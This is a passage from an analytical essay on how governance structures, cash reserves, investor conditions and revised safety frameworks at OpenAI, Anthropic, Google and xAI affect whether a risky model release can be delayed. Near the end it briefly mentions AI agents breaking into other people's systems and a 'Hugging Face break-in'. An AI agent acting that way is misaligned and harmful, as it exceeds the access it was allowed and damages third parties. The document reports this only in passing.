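OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint or remove every director. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions.

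On paper, the committee's power to stop a release is the strongest at any of the four companies. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to leave profit out of such decisions. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the initial decision, so the committee would have to overrule management to stop a release.

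Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

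In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so this wasn't a test of a safety veto. It did show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when the staff can leave together and an investor is ready to hire them.

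Google has no trust or foundation overseeing it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision about a risky model to an internal governance body. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, but that Google, which funded their research, ended the talks in 2021 and kept control.

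Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. He founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC, and announced a $6 billion funding round that month. Impatient shareholders can't force a launch at Google or xAI, but neither company has published a rule that lets anyone outside management halt a release.

### A 90-day delay

Sharma recommends that a company's chief financial officer calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's filings contain enough figures for a rough estimate. In late October, Mowshowitz put its quarterly revenue at $16.8 billion, its money in hand at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives slightly higher figures from an amended filing a week later.

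Suppose Anthropic delays a model that would have added 10% to its revenue.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue lost in 90 days | $1.7 billion |
| Contract payments due in 90 days, if spread evenly over the year | $17.5 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.9 billion |

The lost revenue is 1.3% of the company's cash. The contract payments are ten times larger, but Anthropic owes them whether or not it releases the model, so they aren't a cost of the delay. Even with no revenue, the company could make these payments for a year and have $62 billion left for salaries and everything else, not counting what it raised from its share offering in November.

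The conclusion holds under a harsher assumption. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a leading developer would lose about 16% of its share of one online marketplace every month if it stopped releasing models. If Anthropic lost customers at that rate across its whole business and the market didn't grow, it would lose about 22% of the quarter's revenue, or $3.8 billion. It has more than thirty times that amount in cash.

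So Anthropic can afford to wait 90 days, but its managers would most notice the effect on quarterly results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Losing another $1.7 billion of revenue, with costs unchanged, would have quadrupled that loss to about $2.3 billion. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to explain the result to analysts.

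The share price could matter even more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) called this a slowdown. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news reduced Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, 4% is $60 billion, or 35 times the revenue lost in the 90-day example.

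Investors might react differently to a delay that the company explained as a safety measure. They might also be right to lower the share price if slower growth means Anthropic is falling behind for good. Still, a delay would look far more expensive to a manager who watches the share price than to one who watches the bank account. This is the pressure in Stein's model, and a cash reserve does little to relieve it. The founders' votes protect their jobs, but not the value of the shares they and their employees hold.

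### Waiting for two years

A *compute commitment* is a contract to pay for future computing capacity, often even if the company doesn't use it. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Owed regardless of use |
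| Contracts that are conditional or that Anthropic can end | About $213.8 billion | Some may never fall due |
| Due within a year of September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion | Included in the total |
| Further estimated payments | $150–175 billion | Outside the total |

The second row comes from AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of the money isn't due for years, and nearly half is due by the end of 2030.

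These contracts are based on rapid growth. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. For next year's payments to stay at that share, annual revenue must reach about $120 billion, 77% above the annualized third-quarter rate. A delay that only slows growth can therefore cause trouble later, even if no single quarter looks dangerous.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed flat because it was holding back its new models. Its other costs were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. At that rate it would use up about $33 billion in the first year, a quarter of its cash. The contract payments would then rise to an average of about $114 billion a year, and the remaining cash would last another 15 or 16 months. Anthropic could therefore wait a little over two years before it needed money from its share offering, new loans or cancelled contracts.

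This is a crude estimate. Some of the costs probably aren't cash, such as shares given to employees, and a company in trouble would cancel whatever it could. But it suggests that Anthropic's limit is about as long as Waymo ran paid taxis with safety drivers. Anthropic could easily afford to spend a few months closing a reliability gap, but it might need new funding to spend three years on one.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, because most of its compute contracts have no published cancellation terms and the company hasn't had to publish its accounts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of compute contracts at OpenAI, against $671.5 billion at Anthropic on the same basis. If OpenAI can cancel most of its contracts cheaply, it may be freer to wait than Anthropic.

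Google can pay for a delay from its profits, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. SpaceX raised $85 billion when it went public in 2026, enough to cover seven years of xAI's spending at its reported 2025 rate of about $1 billion a month. Both companies could therefore afford to wait 90 days, but both released models in 2025 before publishing the usual safety reports, so having the money doesn't make a company willing to wait.

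### Money with conditions

Some of the money available to Anthropic depends on its growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Google provides up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. This type of milestone rewards a launch. Amazon offers up to $15 billion more in stages, but its milestones are amounts of computing capacity, which a delayed model wouldn't directly affect.

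Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets, and it hadn't drawn any of Google's money by the end of June. The targets themselves are blacked out in the published contract, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a delay would have to be for Anthropic to miss one.

The same documents describe a loan from Broadcom, a chip company, which will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. Interest is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it. A company that used this arrangement would have smaller bills during a delay, so its cash would last longer. But the debt would double in just under eight years, and debt gives owners a reason to take bigger risks.

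OpenAI's investors set conditions on how the company was governed. In October 2024, it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of that year.

This is the clearest case of investors using money to change who controls an AI company. The restructuring they pushed for removed the cap on their returns and could have weakened the company's promises. But the attorneys general strengthened some of those promises by allowing the restructuring only on the condition that the foundation have control over safety.

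### If managers go ahead anyway

Shareholders who think Anthropic has broken the terms of the trust can go to court only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes. Sharma adds that they must have held those votes for a year and keep them until the case ends. Trustees' shares and the founders' special share don't count.

The ownership threshold is very high. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. It sold 1.127 billion, or about 7%, in its offering (Anthropic, 2026). If only half of the company's shares counted towards the threshold, a group would need to own about $70 billion worth at the offering price. Investors who first bought shares in the offering cannot qualify before November 2027.

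The company itself, the trustees and the founders can also enforce the agreement. The trustees are the most likely to do it, since the founders might be the ones breaking it.

Suing over the public benefit duty is cheaper, since Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company do so if they hold $2 million of its shares. But a court will normally accept any decision that informed and disinterested directors could reasonably have made. People who own no shares can't sue over this duty, even if the company's product injured them. In 2021, law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the stated purposes of major public benefit corporations and found most too vague to be legally significant.

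At OpenAI, the foundation can replace the company's directors, and the attorneys general can enforce the conditions they negotiated. Enforcement by the attorneys general is an advantage because they don't profit from a launch. But they would still have to find out that someone had broken a condition, and OpenAI decides what most outsiders see.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers, including all four companies, to publish and follow a safety framework, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In the 90-day example, a company would gain $1.7 billion by releasing on time. Raub's rule is that a hostage must be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, so the maximum fine would have to be about 1,700 times larger. The law may do more good by making violations public than through its fines.

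| Company | Who can stop a release | Money for a 90-day delay | If managers bypass the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, board | Ample cash | Trust can replace most directors; shareholders can rarely sue over the trust |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, foundation's safety committee | Cash not published | Foundation can replace directors; attorneys general can act |
| Google | Management | Large profits | No special remedy published |
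| xAI | Management, under Musk | Backed by SpaceX | No special remedy published |

Sharma recommends that, before a release, a company record who overrode a safeguard and why. None of the four companies is known to have fully adopted such a rule. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees. An evaluator inside the company could notice a bypassed rule within days, though the promise would be stronger if Anthropic couldn't withdraw the access during a dispute.

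### Rewriting the promise

A company can change a safety rule it finds too burdensome instead of breaking it. In its original safety framework of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In an October 2024 version, the company added that it might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent safeguards.

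In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says its safeguards will remain more protective than the other developer's.

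The clause is reasonable in that keeping a dangerous ability out of one more model protects few people if the ability is already freely available. But the clause also lets one company relax its rules because another has, and a third can then cite both. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a framework that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest measures are now in the second group. The company also promises regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. According to Time magazine, it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

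One of the company's reasons was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments hadn't passed the rules it had hoped for, and that no company could reach the highest level of security on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

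Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, called the change understandable but a bad sign, because methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. That criticism is hard to answer, because a company that replaces thresholds with risk reports can explain why its latest model is acceptable, and outsiders lose a way to tell when it has broken its word.

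Both companies were raising large sums at the time. OpenAI published its clause two weeks after announcing the SoftBank round. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, and another $65 billion in May. Anthropic had made the promise when a pause would have cost it little and dropped it once a pause would have been very expensive, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

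But the timing doesn't show that investors caused the changes. These companies raise money so often that almost any announcement falls near a funding round. Both cited competition as the reason, and even a company with no investors would have lost more by pausing as a rival progressed. As with release dates, more capital probably strengthens the competitive pressure.

In February 2026, Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the military labelled it a security risk. The refusal makes it harder to argue that Anthropic simply gives in when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

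The difference may be how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping each promise. Refusing the military lost it some customers and possibly won it others. A long pause could have ended its position as a leading developer, which it considers necessary for its mission as well as its revenue. Companies seem to keep promises longer when doing so doesn't help a rival catch up.

### How outside money weakens a promise

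Legal scholars call a company's tendency to put profit ahead of its other purposes *amoral drift*. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who showed in 2017 how this can happen even when every shareholder has a conscience.

Suppose 1,000 people each own one share, worth $100, in a clean factory. A buyer who plans to pollute offers $110 per share. Each owner would give up $50 to prevent the pollution, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that one share will decide the outcome. Selling therefore seems to gain each owner $10, against an expected moral loss of about 50 cents. Everybody sells, although as a group they would rather have kept the factory clean.

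Anthropic's founders can prevent this kind of takeover with their special share, which lapses once their group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, who would then decide the outcome.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argued that AI companies can drift even when outside shareholders have no control. The companies need scarce researchers and vast amounts of capital, so researchers and funders have power that no charter gives them. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft showed this in 2023. At Anthropic, employees can already help overrule the trust, and the share offering has made many of them richer.

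Employees can also push for caution. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Many of the companies' employees had also signed the letter on slowing down. But if those who care most about safety leave, those still there to vote may be more interested in the share price.

### How it can strengthen one

Anthropic's $131.9 billion came almost entirely from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and spent very little of it. Without that money, a 90-day delay would threaten its survival, as it did for Starsky and Babylon. Investors can do harm mostly through what they expect in return, and Anthropic's share structure limits how far they can enforce those expectations.

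Selling shares to the public has also forced Anthropic to disclose a great deal. In early October, loops could only guess at the terms of the trust, but three weeks later anybody could read them. If a company makes a false statement in a prospectus, buyers can recover their losses without showing that it lied on purpose, so a company that described safety tests it hadn't done would be taking a serious legal risk.

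This protection depends on wording. According to Sharma, Anthropic tells investors that its assessments *may* lead it to delay or withhold a model. Anthropic could release every model on schedule and that statement would still be true. Investors can sue only over their own losses, so they could not recover anything for a failure that harms the public but not the share price.

Two readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagreed about how frank it is. Nolan called its warnings perhaps the wildest that any company preparing to go public has made, and quoted one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both may be right, because lawyers want a prospectus to disclose every risk, while the people selling the shares want it to sound calm.

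Customers could reward careful developers. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year, and a bank or hospital has good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into other people's systems. But such customers have less reason to care about a disaster that would hurt everybody, whichever supplier they chose. Insurers may not make up for this, since Anthropic warns that the whole industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

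### Altman's case for staying private

In a Fortune interview published on September 12, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because, with so much happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment". He said he was happy to do the necessary work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also argued that OpenAI needs to be free to make decisions that aren't obviously good for its shareholders.

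Stein's model supports this, because a company about to sell shares has a stronger reason to impress the market. But safety was probably not the original reason for waiting. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its share offering. The main concern then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its offering and quickly fallen. The summer's incidents may then have settled the decision.

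OpenAI also still answers to investors as a private company. It has $730 billion of compute contracts and shareholders who expect to sell one day, and the public knows less about its finances than about Anthropic's. Two weeks after the interview, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A public offering that autumn would have made that decision more awkward, so postponing the offering may have helped.

Anthropic made the opposite choice. Amodei called for the industry to slow down on the day the interview came out, and the company's shares began trading about ten weeks later. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit the evaluators on its own but won't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The offering gave Anthropic more money to fund a long delay, but also far more shareholders who would notice one.
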